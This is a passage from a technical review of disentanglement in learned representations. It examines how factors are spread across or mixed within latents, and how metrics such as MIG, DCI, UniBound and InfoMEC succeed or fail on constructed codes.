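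Ridgeway and Mozer state the claim but don't test it. In their experiments on photographs of people and birds, every code had 500 latents, so they had no minimal code to compare against. The rotation results come closest to a test, but they show the benefit of adding coordinates that the factor needs, not of adding copies. *Representations of 3D Rotations* (2026) reports that the six-coordinate code is more common in practice than the five-coordinate one because it is simpler and numerically more stable, which hints that a little surplus helps.

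Even if copies help a network learn, exact copies can be deleted after training without losing information. This argument therefore supports allowing copies during training, but gives little reason to keep them in the finished code.

### Four kinds of spreading

The arguments so far cover several different situations. A factor can occupy two latents in at least four ways, and they differ in how much each latent reveals by itself:

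| Kind | Factor | Latents | Bits from either latent alone | Bits from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | a fair coin | the coin, twice | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinates | one of eight evenly spaced angles | its cosine and sine | 2.25 | 3 |
| Sum of parts | how many of two lamps are on | the state of each lamp | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Joint code | a fair coin | a second coin, and whether the two coins match | 0 | 1 |

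When two latents are copies of a factor, either one is enough to read it, but changing the factor consistently requires changing both. When the latents are coordinates of the factor, each one narrows down its value and the two together determine it. When the factor is a sum of parts, each latent has its own meaning and the factor is their total. Feature splitting in language models, where one broad feature breaks up into narrower ones, is a similar case.

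The joint code is the hardest to detect, because someone who inspects the latents one at a time will conclude that the factor is missing. *Who Guards the Guardians?* gives the example of a voltage V = √(a₁² + a₂²) with latents a₁ and a₂, and says that neither latent alone predicts V. This is only approximately true, because V is always at least |a₁|, so a large |a₁| guarantees a large V. The two coins are a stricter example.

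The case against requiring compactness is strongest when the latents are coordinates of a single factor, because a circle or a rotation needs more than one coordinate. When the factor is a sum of parts, finer labels may restore compactness. When the latents are copies, the only argument for allowing them is the untested claim about training. None of these arguments is a reason to want a joint code.

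### Copies and circles under the scores

MIG is 0 for every row of the table, because the two latents are always equally informative.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested the scores on two of these kinds. They built three codes by hand, each with eight latents. The first contains the cosine and sine of each of four angles, the second two copies of each of four factors, and the third four copies of each of two factors. All three are modular and determine every factor.

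| Code | MIG | SAP | Completeness, forest | Completeness, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Two copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Four copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Of these scores, only completeness with a random forest separates two copies from four. Its values are close to those the formula gives when the latents are equally important, which are 0.67 for two latents out of eight and 0.33 for four. But it gives the same 0.7 to two copies as to a cosine and sine, even though one of the copies is redundant and the cosine and sine are both needed. Removing one latent and retraining the probe would distinguish the two cases.

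The perfect scores with the lasso are false. For the copies, the probe relied on only one of them. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, but the penalty is the same whether a weight of 1 goes to one copy or is divided between two, so the fitting procedure must also contribute. For the cosine and sine, the low explicitness score of 0.6 at least shows that the linear probe has missed something, but the copies have an explicitness of 1.0, which gives no sign of a problem.

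A score that matches each factor to a single latent also penalises spreading. One such score, the mean correlation coefficient, finds the best one-to-one matching between factors and latents and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. *Who Guards the Guardians?* reports that 25 of the 62 papers it surveyed used it. In the paper's tests, the code determined every factor throughout, but the coefficient fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI modularity stayed near 1.

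### Scoring blocks of latents

One remedy is to score blocks of latents instead of single latents, so that a factor can fill a block without a penalty. The symmetry-based definition of Higgins and colleagues allows blocks of any dimension.

*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) uses this idea to score models that divide a picture into objects and give each object a block of latents, or slot. The method sums the entries of the importance table within each block of latents and each group of factors, then applies the usual entropy formulas to the smaller table. If every block is a single latent and every group a single factor, this gives the ordinary DCI scores.

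In the running example, z1 and z2 both mix size and hue, while z3 and z4 are the cosine and sine of the angle. The scores depend on how we group them:

| Blocks of latents | Groups of factors | Completeness | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1, z2, z3, z4 | size, hue, angle | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| z1, z2, (z3, z4) | size, hue, angle | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| (z1, z2), (z3, z4) | size, hue, angle | 1 | 0.58 |
| (z1, z2), (z3, z4) | (size, hue), angle | 1 | 1 |

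Joining z3 and z4 removes the penalty for the angle, which is the purpose of the method. Joining z1 and z2 as well makes completeness perfect, but modularity falls because the new block carries two factors. If we then also count size and hue as one factor, both scores are perfect even though size and hue are still mixed. Someone who chooses the groups after seeing the table can therefore improve the scores without improving the code.

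### How to choose the blocks

To avoid this circularity, the blocks must be defined independently of the scores. In Dang-Nhu's models, the architecture fixes which latents form a slot without using the factors. But it does not fix which slot holds which object, and the order can change from picture to picture. Dang-Nhu's algorithm therefore alternates between fitting a probe and reordering each picture's slots to minimize the probe's error. The reordering uses the true factor values, so some circularity remains, and a poor code might score better than it should. As a check, Dang-Nhu compared the chosen orders with orders based on the overlap of the objects in the picture. They agreed exactly in 62% of cases, against less than 1% by chance.

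Symmetries do not determine how to divide the factors either. For an object moving on a grid, Higgins and colleagues note that a code mixing horizontal and vertical position is entangled if the two count as separate factors, but disentangled if position counts as one factor. They assume a useful division is given, and suggest that an agent could discover one by acting on the world and observing what stays the same.

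Engels and colleagues use a statistical test that needs no labels. They start from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and group the vectors that point in similar directions. A group counts as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle counts as irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility.

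The test has limits, some of which Engels and colleagues acknowledge. Real data never satisfies the definition exactly, so the scores measure a degree of reducibility, and the user has to decide how much is enough. The test also allows only rotations and shifts. If size and hue are normally distributed, it splits the block (z1, z2) into their sum and difference rather than size and hue themselves. If they are uniformly distributed, no rotation makes the parts independent, so the test counts the block as irreducible although it contains two independent factors.

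An irreducible block can also encode a factor other than the one it is named for. Gupta and colleagues gave models sentences that indicated one of two days with varying certainty. As the certainty fell, the activation moved towards the centre of the weekday circle, and when both days were equally likely, its distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller. The angle in this plane gives the day, while the distance from the centre depends on the certainty. A score that treats the plane as the weekday block, with no label for certainty, would miss this second factor.

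## Several factors carried by one latent

A latent that carries several factors always violates modularity, but the practical effects depend on how it combines them. It may add the factors together, store them side by side like the digits of a longer number, or record only how they relate to each other.

### Rotation

Suppose a perfect code has two latents, size and hue, which are independent and have unit variance. Rotating it by 45° gives

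- z1 = (size − hue)/√2
- z2 = (size + hue)/√2

A linear probe recovers size as (z1 + z2)/√2 and hue as (z2 − z1)/√2, so the rotated code is as explicit as the original. But the probe relies equally on both latents for each factor, so DCI modularity and compactness both fall from 1 to 0. Even a rotation of 10° lowers them to 0.39.

In the running example, the two latents that mix size and hue have a correlation of 0.6, so someone might notice that they overlap. If a rotation mixes uncorrelated factors of equal variance, the resulting latents are also uncorrelated, so the mixing can't be detected from their correlation.

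### Packing

Suppose size and hue are numbers between 0 and 1, and a single latent alternates their decimal digits. If size is 0.274 and hue is 0.816, the latent is 0.287146. The code is compact, and a decoder can recover both factors by reading every other digit. But a linear probe recovers only size well, just as it recovers only length well from the earlier code 10 × length + width.

Packing several factors into one latent divides its capacity between them without adding to it. If noise leaves only the first four digits reliable, the decoder gets two digits of each factor, whereas a latent that held only size would give four digits of size.

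The packed latent also jumps from 0.289196 to 0.380106 when size rises from 0.299 to 0.300 and hue stays at 0.816. Any lossless packing of two continuous factors must jump somewhere. The possible pairs of size and hue fill a square, which contains circles, and as shown earlier, no continuous latent can give every point on a circle its own value. Factors with a few separate values, as in the earlier latent 2a + b, don't have this problem.

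### Joint coding

Let a and b be independent binary factors, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The earlier latent that records whether they agree is equivalent to their exclusive-or (XOR), x, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. It carries 1 bit of information about the pair but none about either factor alone.

Suppose a latent x records whether the sum of two independent binary factors is odd, where each factor is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a table of mutual information between latents and single factors, x has a row of zeros, just like a dead latent. Adding a column for every pair of factors would show that x carries information. It would still miss a latent that records whether the sum of three such factors is odd, because that latent has no mutual information with any one factor or any pair.

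An importance table from a nonlinear probe can mislead in another way. In the code (a, x), a probe needs both latents to recover b. If a random forest relies on them equally, the table is:

| Latent | Factor a | Factor b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| x | 0 | 0.5 |

The DCI modularity score is 0.08 for the latent that copies a exactly and 1 for x, which depends on both factors. By this measure, the copy of a is badly mixed and x is a pure latent for b. This happens because a probe for b has to use a to decode x.

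### Unique, redundant and joint information

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, compare each latent with all the others together. They use a framework that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010 to divide the information about a factor v into four parts. If z is one latent and z′ is the rest of the code, the parts are:

- the information unique to z (U)
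- the information unique to z′ (U′)
- the redundant information, which either z or z′ provides alone (R)
- the joint information, which only z and z′ together provide (J), also called complementary or synergistic information

Three equations connect them to ordinary mutual information:

- I(v; z) = U + R
- I(v; z′) = U′ + R
- I(v; z, z′) = U + U′ + R + J

No part may be negative. Four short codes show what the equations imply for the factor b, with z as the first latent:

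| Code | Unique to z | Redundant | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b, a) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (b, b) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b, a − b) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

In the last code, each latent alone gives half a bit about b, and both together give 1 bit. The latents may give different halves, in which case all the information is unique, or the same half, in which case the remaining half bit is joint. The equations allow both answers because there are three equations and four unknowns.

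Researchers have proposed many competing measures for partial information decomposition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews them, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports further inconsistencies in the framework.

Tokui and Sato avoid choosing a definition by computing the range that the equations allow for each part. Their score, UniBound, uses the lower limit for unique information:

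UniBound = (1/N) Σₖ max_z [ I(vₖ; z) − I(vₖ; z′) ]₊ / H(vₖ),

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with 0. The formula resembles the mutual information gap (MIG), except that MIG compares the best latent only with the second-best. The difference matters for a code such as (a, b, a + b, a − b), which contains a perfect code and a rotated copy of it. Its MIG is 0.5, because each latent in the copy gives half a bit about each factor. Its UniBound is 0, because the other latents together determine any factor without its best latent.

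With more factors, the rotated copy is harder to detect one latent at a time. Tokui and Sato analysed a code for five normally distributed factors with a little noise, and added a rotated copy. As the copy became more precise, MIG fell only from 1.63 to 1.47, while UniBound fell from 1.63 to 0. (The scores can exceed 1 because the factors are continuous.)

Tokui and Sato found similar differences when they trained several types of VAE, each with six latents, on dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 pictures of simple shapes. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE had a higher MIG than the β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it encoded factors redundantly across several latents. β-TCVAE encoded orientation mostly as joint information. These results come from the best four of eight training runs on each score, so they may not describe a typical run.

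UniBound does not detect every kind of mixing. If the first latent is 2a + b and the second is dead, the score is 1, since all the information about each factor is unique to the first latent. To find such mixing, one can instead decompose the information that the factors give about a latent. The conditional measure of Dorrell and colleagues does part of this decomposition. It measures the information that a factor adds about a latent once the other factors are known, which is the sum of the factor's unique and joint information.

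### When latents are scarce

If a code has fewer latents than factors, some latents must carry several factors or some factors must be left out. Suppose one latent can take 100 different values, and size and hue are uniform between 0 and 1. If the latent encodes size alone, a decoder can only guess hue, and the mean squared errors for the two factors add up to about 0.083. If it encodes each factor in ten steps, they add up to 0.0017, about a fiftieth as much.

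This advantage depends on a nonlinear decoder. With a linear decoder, using one latent to encode two independent factors of equal variance is no better than copying one of them, because of the earlier limit on the variance one latent can explain.

Sharing a latent also causes few decoding errors when factors are rarely present at the same time. If a and b are usually 0 and never negative, the latent a − b is positive when only a is present and negative when only b is present. A decoder can recover a from the positive part of the latent and b from the size of the negative part. It makes mistakes only when both are present, which happens in 1 case in 10,000 if each is independently present 1% of the time.

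### When combinations need to be readable

Mixed latents can be useful even when there are enough latents for every factor. The code (a, b) is modular, compact and explicit, but no linear probe can compute the exclusive-or of a and b from it. The exclusive-or is 1 when only one factor is 1, so a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t would need w₁ > t and w₂ > t, which together give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The exclusive-or is 0 in the other two cases, so the probe would also need 0 ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, which together give w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t. No weights and threshold can satisfy both requirements.

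Adding the latent m = ab lets a linear probe compute the exclusive-or of a and b, which equals a + b − 2m. Adding a linear mixture such as a + b would not help, because a linear probe can already compute it from a and b.

Explicitness for the factors therefore differs from explicitness for functions of the factors. The code (a, b) is explicit for both factors but not for their exclusive-or, while (a, x) is explicit for a and the exclusive-or but not for b. A three-latent code that includes the mixed latent m is explicit for a, b and their exclusive-or.

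Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for neurons that respond to several variables. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) reports that neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of task aspects. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) cites this work for the point that a perfectly factorised code severely limits the responses a linear readout can produce.

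Bernardi and colleagues also ask whether a decoder still works in conditions it was not trained on. For example, a decoder might learn to read the value of a using only cases with b = 1, and then be tested on cases with b = 0. The code (a, b) passes this test because the same direction separates the values of a in both cases.

A small nonlinear mixture can preserve this kind of generalisation. Let the third latent be m = c·ab, where c sets its strength. For a decoder that learns to read a where b = 1 and places its threshold halfway between the two examples, the outcome depends on c:

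- At c = 0.5, it scores each input by a + 0.5m, with a threshold of 0.625. The cases with b = 0 score 0 and 1, so it reads both correctly.
- At c = 2, it scores each input by a + 2m, with a threshold of 2.5. The cases with b = 0 still score 0 and 1, so it misreads a = 1.

To read the exclusive-or, a probe must give m a weight of −2/c. When the mixture is weak, c is small and this weight magnifies any noise in m.

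### Mixed codes in brains and networks

Bernardi and colleagues looked for codes with both advantages in monkeys. The animals saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button, and the correct responses and rewards changed between two unannounced contexts. Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two equal groups. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and trained a linear decoder for each division.

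Just before an image appeared, the decoders' average accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas, significantly higher than a perfectly factorised code with the same generalisation would allow. But decoders for the context and the previous reward worked in conditions they had not been trained on. The neural codes therefore kept some of the structure of a factorised code while allowing many other combinations to be decoded.

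Bernardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in an artificial network they trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, linear decoders averaged 0.96 accuracy across all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups. Only the decoders for the two trained properties generalised significantly to digits left out of their training.

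It is less clear how much brains rely on nonlinear mixing. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one indicated the direction of the reward. A relatively small number of neurons that mixed the two cues nonlinearly represented this direction accurately. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal and parietal areas it examined. Readability may not be the only reason for mixing, since *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes are more reliable and efficient even without linear decoding.

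### Energy and nonnegativity

If mixed codes have advantages, we need to explain why a network would learn modular ones. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, propose two constraints taken from neurons. Firing rates cannot be negative, and high firing rates use more energy, which they measure as the average sum of the squared latents.

Suppose two independent factors are each uniform between −1 and 1, with variance 1/3. A modular code must add 1 to each factor to keep its latents nonnegative. The penalty on each latent, its mean square, is then 1/3 + 1² = 4/3, and the total penalty is 8/3. If we rotate the factors by 45°, each mixed latent can fall to −√2, because both factors can be at their extremes at once. The code must then add √2 to each latent, which raises the total penalty to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3.

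Whittington and colleagues prove that among linear, nonnegative codes with the same total variance, every code with the lowest energy is modular. Such a code need not be compact, because replacing a latent with four copies at half strength leaves the total energy unchanged. Each copy uses a quarter of the original's energy.

They also claimed a more general result for networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, but the published proof contained an error. The corrected theorem covers only codes that are linear functions of the factors, and requires fixed total read-out weights and a particular form of mixing. Without linearity it fails, as their own counterexample shows. Let u and v be the two factors after a 45° rotation, and use the four latents

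max(u, 0), max(−u, 0), max(v, 0), max(−v, 0).

The latents cannot be negative, so the code needs no added constant. Its energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same total size. Every latent mixes both factors. Applying the same construction to the original factors gives a modular code with the same energy, so energy gives no reason to prefer either set of axes in this case.

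The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues found that their energy and nonnegativity constraints also produced modular latents in nonlinear autoencoders. In deep networks trained on nonlinearly transformed data, the early layers stayed mixed and only later layers became modular. However, the counterexample suggests that something besides these constraints, perhaps the training process, contributes to modularity.

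### The range of joint values

The energy argument depends on both factors being able to reach their extremes together. Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact condition from this for linear codes with more latents than factors, again assuming nonnegative latents and penalties on activity and weights.

In the simplest case, the factors are uncorrelated and have ranges centred on zero. Let B be the constant that a mixed latent needs to stay nonnegative, and let B₁ and B₂ be the constants needed by two separate latents with the same weights. Mixing saves energy if

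B² < B₁² + B₂².

If both factors can reach their lowest values together, B = B₁ + B₂ and mixing never saves energy. Suppose instead that the possible pairs fill the diamond where the two factors' absolute values add up to at most 1. Each factor still reaches −1 on its own, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1. Their sum never falls below −1, so B is also 1, and mixing uses less energy.

The general condition also accounts for correlations, but correlated factors can still have modular latents. If every combination of extreme values occurs, the optimal code is modular, however rare some combinations are. In the earlier fruit example, shape and colour match in 90% of the pictures, but yellow strawberries and red bananas also occur, so the theory predicts separate latents. Removing a single data point can change the prediction if the range loses a critical corner, and Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this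 in a test.

This sensitivity comes partly from the assumption of perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the optimal code ignored very rare combinations.

They then tested the idea on nonlinear networks, including the quantised autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues trained on rendered images. Removing corners from the factors' range of joint values made the latents much more mixed. Adding correlations while keeping the corners, or removing data from the middle, had less effect. The exact condition applies only to the linear case, but the general pattern seems to hold in nonlinear networks too.

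A latent that encodes a single unmeasured factor can appear to mix several measured ones if they are correlated with it. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded only one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third would appear to respond to both. Conditioning on the known factors cannot correct this, because the factor that drives those units is unmeasured.

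### The rotation objection

A rotated code contains the same information as the original, and a linear probe can decode it equally well. Bernardi and colleagues note that rotation also preserves a linear decoder's ability to generalise to new conditions. One could therefore argue that the rotated code is not entangled but only described along the wrong axes, and that modularity depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

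The objection is strongest when the factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The codes then form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so their distribution can't show which axes match the factors without labels or further assumptions. The standard Gaussian that VAEs use as their target is also round, so matching it does not by itself align latents with factors.

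The training loss may also stay the same when the latent axes are rotated. Ridgeway and Mozer point out that their loss changes under rotation, unlike the other deep-embedding losses they compare it with. Training with their loss therefore favors latents that line up with the factors.

But the axes matter for many uses of a code. Changing one latent of a rotated code changes both size and hue, and a nonnegative linear code may need more energy. Rotating the code back is easy with labels, but without them, finding the right rotation for a ten-latent code means choosing 45 independent angles. The objection is therefore convincing for someone who only trains linear probes with labels, but much less so for someone who wants to interpret or change individual latents.

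There may be no single correct set of axes, because whether a code is modular depends on which quantities count as the factors. Suppose a code for rectangles has two latents, the logarithms of length and width. Rotating it by 45° gives the logarithms of area and of the ratio of length to width, apart from a constant scale. The rotated code is mixed if the factors are length and width, but modular if they are area and shape.

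The range condition is one way to choose between the two lists. If length and width vary independently between fixed limits, their logarithms fill a rectangle, and the theory of Dorrell and colleagues favours latents for length and width. If area and shape vary independently instead, it favours latents for area and shape. But the condition doesn't depend on what the code is for. Someone who needs to adjust a rectangle's area without changing its shape would want latents for area and shape in either case.

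## Whether existing scores keep the three criteria apart

A score for one criterion should change with that criterion and not with the other two. Trained models are poorly suited to checking this, because nobody knows exactly how their latents depend on the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues instead wrote codes directly as formulas of the factors, so they could change one property at a time. Their main tests use eight independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, and eight latents. They drew 20,000 samples and averaged the scores over 100 repetitions.

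### Adding noise

In the first test, each latent is a blend of one factor v and independent noise n:

z = (1 − α)v + αn.

As long as α is below 1, each latent carries exactly one factor and each factor occupies one latent, so only explicitness should fall as the noise grows.

Most explicitness scores fell steadily, but so did the modularity and compactness scores that use mutual information. For example, when the factor and the noise have equal weight, the latent carries at most 0.72 bits of information about the factor. A factor sorted into ten bins has an entropy of 3.32 bits, so MIG cannot exceed 0.22, even though the code is perfectly compact.

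The DCI scores did better, but partly because the lasso probe inflated them. With the lasso, modularity and compactness were both above 0.3 even for pure noise. The lasso finds a few weights by chance and sets others to zero, which makes the latents look selective. For example, a latent with equal weights for four of the eight factors and zero for the rest would have a modularity score of 1 − log₈ 4 = 0.33. A random forest probe did not have this problem.

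Ridgeway and Mozer's template score also overrates noise, because it divides by the largest value in the row, however small that value is. If estimation error produced a tiny mutual information with one factor and 80% as much with each of the other seven, the score would be 0.36.

### Mixing neighbouring factors

The second test arranges the factors in a ring. Each latent is 1 − α times its own factor plus α times the factor before it, with α rising from 0 to 0.5. Modularity and compactness should now fall while explicitness stays high. (At exactly 0.5 the code does lose something. With eight latents, adding and subtracting them alternately always gives zero, and a linear probe can explain at most 7/8 of each factor's variance.)

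The measures of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih stayed high throughout. Both hold one factor fixed and identify the latents that vary least. In the ring, fixing a factor reduces the variation in two neighbouring latents, and the pair is different for each factor. A classifier can learn to tell these pairs apart, so the measure of Higgins and colleagues still gave a perfect score at α = 0.5.

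Most of the other scores fell as they should, but some reached 0 as soon as two factors shared a latent equally, so they would have been no lower if all eight factors had shared it. Carbonneau and colleagues prefer the DCI scores here because these reach 0 only when a latent matters equally for every factor.

That advantage depends on the probe. At α = 1/3, each latent mixes two factors with weights 2/3 and 1/3, which would give a DCI modularity of 0.69 if those weights were used as the importances. But to recover one factor, a linear probe has to subtract the neighbouring factor, then correct for that factor's neighbour, and so on round the ring, with weights that halve at each step. The resulting importance table gives 0.35 for both modularity and compactness, although each latent still carries only two factors.

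### Curved relations and unmeasured factors

In the third test, each latent is an increasing function of one factor, and the function becomes more and more curved. The lasso's explicitness score and SAP both fell, and Carbonneau and colleagues count both drops as failures. This seems right for SAP, since curvature does not affect compactness. For explicitness, it depends on the definition, because a factor that a linear probe can no longer recover is less explicit in Ridgeway and Mozer's sense.

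Binning caused a clearer error. At the strongest curvature, about 97% of the samples fall into the middle two of ten equally wide bins. The binned latent then has an entropy of about 1.2 bits, so MIG cannot exceed about 0.37, even though the unbinned latent determines the factor exactly. Random forests handled the curved codes well.

In the fourth test, the code stays perfect but the experimenter measures fewer factors. A latent that encodes an unmeasured factor then looks dead. The template score fell, although the code had not changed. If dead latents count as 0, measuring four of the eight factors halves the score. The DCI scores were unaffected because they give dead latents no weight.

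### Different rankings of the same models

To see whether such differences matter in practice, Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE on two standard image datasets, Cars3D and small NORB. They used 36 configurations, combining six values of β with six code lengths from 2 to 64, and ranked the 36 models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were partly reversed. Two people tuning the same model with different scores could therefore have chosen different settings, even if both scores were meant for the same criterion.

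Code length probably explains some of the disagreement between scores, since completeness depends on it directly and MIG does not. Pairs of scores that agreed or disagreed strongly on one dataset mostly did so on the other, which suggests that the disagreement comes from differences in what the scores measure rather than from chance.

### Lost factors

Shruti Joshi and colleagues used the same approach in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, published in February 2026. Their standard set-up has 5 factors and 1,000 samples, a fifth of which are held out for testing probes. They focus on DCI modularity, the mean correlation coefficient and the variance that a probe explains (R²), and ask whether a high score shows that a code has recovered the factors.

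In one test, a code copies only some of ten independent factors. Joshi and colleagues report that DCI modularity stays perfect even when the code leaves out nine of them. They also prove that both modularity and completeness approach 1 as the amount of data grows. A missing factor adds nothing to the importance table, so it has no weight in the averages.

Another of their plots, however, shows DCI modularity declining steadily as factors disappear. The scaling of the importance table may explain the difference. If each column is scaled to sum to 1, even a probe that has learned nothing assigns importances that total 1. A code with one remaining latent then has a row of ten 1s, and its modularity is 0. Without the scaling, the same row has a single nonzero entry, and the modularity is 1.

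A score of 1 is arguably correct here, because the remaining latent carries one factor, which is all modularity requires. Informativeness measures whether the code covers the other factors. In this test the informativeness score, R², was close to the share of factors that survived, or about 0.1 for one factor in ten, so the two scores together describe the code accurately. Zhang and Sugiyama give the extreme case of a code that never changes, which is perfectly modular but useless. The finding is still a good reason not to report DCI modularity alone as evidence that a model has found the factors.

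Informativeness can also be misleading when some factors are redundant. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a code that contains the current and the resistance can omit the voltage without losing information. Joshi and colleagues found that their probes could recover an omitted factor that was the cube of another, but not one that depended on two others, so the code looked incomplete even though it wasn't. A probe that could learn the relation would presumably correct this.

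### Extra latents and few samples

Correlated factors and extra latents can also produce false scores. Joshi and colleagues tested codes in which every latent is a linear mixture of five factors. DCI modularity rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every latent was still a mixture. This is likely because a larger set of random mixtures contains some that one factor happens to dominate, and the probe can rely on those. A given factor typically accounts for about half the variance of the mixture it dominates most in a set of five, and about 80% in a set of fifty.

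Scores can also be too low, as the mean correlation coefficient is for an unmixed code that spreads each factor over several latents. The direction of these errors is less certain, because the paper's overview reports the opposite pattern, in which the correlation coefficient rises for mixed codes and DCI modularity falls for unmixed ones. With twenty factors and forty latents, the scores still separated mixed codes from unmixed ones.

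The last test uses codes made of random numbers, which should score 0. The mean correlation coefficient rewards high correlations, and with many latents and few samples, some are high by chance. For n samples and m latents, Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound of √(2 ln m / n):

| Latents per sample | Observed score | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
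| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

They conclude that the number of latents per sample determines the error, and call the coefficient unreliable when this ratio exceeds 0.1. Their formula does not quite support this, because it depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of latents. The bounds in the table match a code of ten latents, so the score of 0.83 seems to come from only about 20 samples. With 4,096 latents and 500 samples, the ratio is above eight, but the bound is only 0.18. A score for a random code of the same size is therefore a better guide than a fixed limit on the ratio.

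DCI modularity rose moderately on random codes when there were few samples. R² stayed near 0, because chance patterns do not help a probe on held-out data.

### InfoMEC

Hsu and colleagues designed InfoMEC to avoid several of these errors. It consists of three scores, named InfoM, InfoE and InfoC after modularity, explicitness and compactness. InfoM and InfoC use a table of normalised mutual information,

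Rₖⱼ = I(vₖ; zⱼ) / H(vₖ),

the fraction of the uncertainty about factor vₖ that latent zⱼ removes. For N factors and M active latents, the scores are

InfoM = ( meanⱼ [ maxₖ Rₖⱼ / Σₖ Rₖⱼ ] − 1/N ) / ( 1 − 1/N ),

InfoC = ( meanₖ [ maxⱼ Rₖⱼ / Σⱼ Rₖⱼ ] − 1/M ) / ( 1 − 1/M ),

InfoE = meanₖ [ I_V(z → vₖ) / H_V(vₖ) ].

InfoM is the rescaled largest share introduced earlier, averaged over latents, and InfoC does the same for factors. InfoE is the earlier explicitness score based on usable information for linear probes. If we use the running example's importance table as the values of R, InfoM is 0.81 and InfoC is 0.56.

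The first fix, from Hsu and colleagues, is to replace binning for continuous latents with an estimate of mutual information based on the distances between neighbouring samples. When they scored three models with both methods, the results changed drastically with the choice of bins but hardly at all with the number of neighbours.

The second repair removes inactive latents before averaging. A discrete latent counts as inactive if its value never changes, and a continuous latent does if its range is less than a twentieth of the largest range in the code.

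InfoM and InfoC also need no probe. DCI does, and Hsu and colleagues found its scores highly sensitive to the maximum depth of the trees it uses. They warn that modularity and completeness are easy to overestimate unless the depth is tuned for accurate prediction. Shallow trees can use only a few latents, which makes a code look more modular and compact than it is. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that overfitted forests instead lead to underestimates of both scores.

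Hsu and colleagues ranked the models in their experiments by both InfoMEC and DCI. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and only 0.59 for compactness. Which of two models counts as more compact can therefore depend on the score used. β-TCVAE scored higher than their own quantised autoencoder by InfoC (0.59 against 0.50) but lower by DCI completeness (0.27 against 0.47).

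InfoMEC's table compares one latent with one factor at a time, so it misses joint coding. Its ratios are meaningless when every entry in the table is estimation error, and in tests by Joshi and colleagues, random codes scored above 0 on InfoM and InfoC. InfoM was undefined with 50 samples. Researchers have still adopted the scores. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), for example, uses them and gives modularity priority when a code cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact.

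### Matching and knocking out latents

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, address two other errors. One is that many scores match each factor to its best latent separately, so two factors may be matched to the same latent. Suppose one latent predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy and a second latent is noise, which gives an MIG of 0.19. If the second latent improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the MIG falls to 0.13, although the code is now closer to having one latent per factor.

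To prevent this, Mahon and colleagues match all the factors at once and allow each latent only one factor. Their first score, single-neuron classification, measures how accurately each matched latent alone predicts its factor, adjusted for chance.

The second error is missing joint coding. For example, the code (b, a, x) represents two independent coins a and b, where x records whether they differ. MIG is 1 because only one latent is informative about each coin by itself, but a and x together also determine b. Neuron knockout, the second score, detects this by removing the matched latent and measuring how much accuracy a neural network loses. Here the network loses no accuracy, so the score is 0.

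On 3D Shapes, a network that read the whole code of a β-VAE predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy, and removing the matched latent lowered its accuracy by only 8 percentage points. Most of the information was therefore also available in the other latents. Knockout does not show whether those latents held copies or mixtures, so a low score can mean a lack of compactness, a lack of modularity or both.

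Mahon and colleagues also tested which scores predict how well a network recognises combinations of shape and size that were absent from training. The correlations were:

| Score | All three datasets | 3D Shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.72 | 0.71 |
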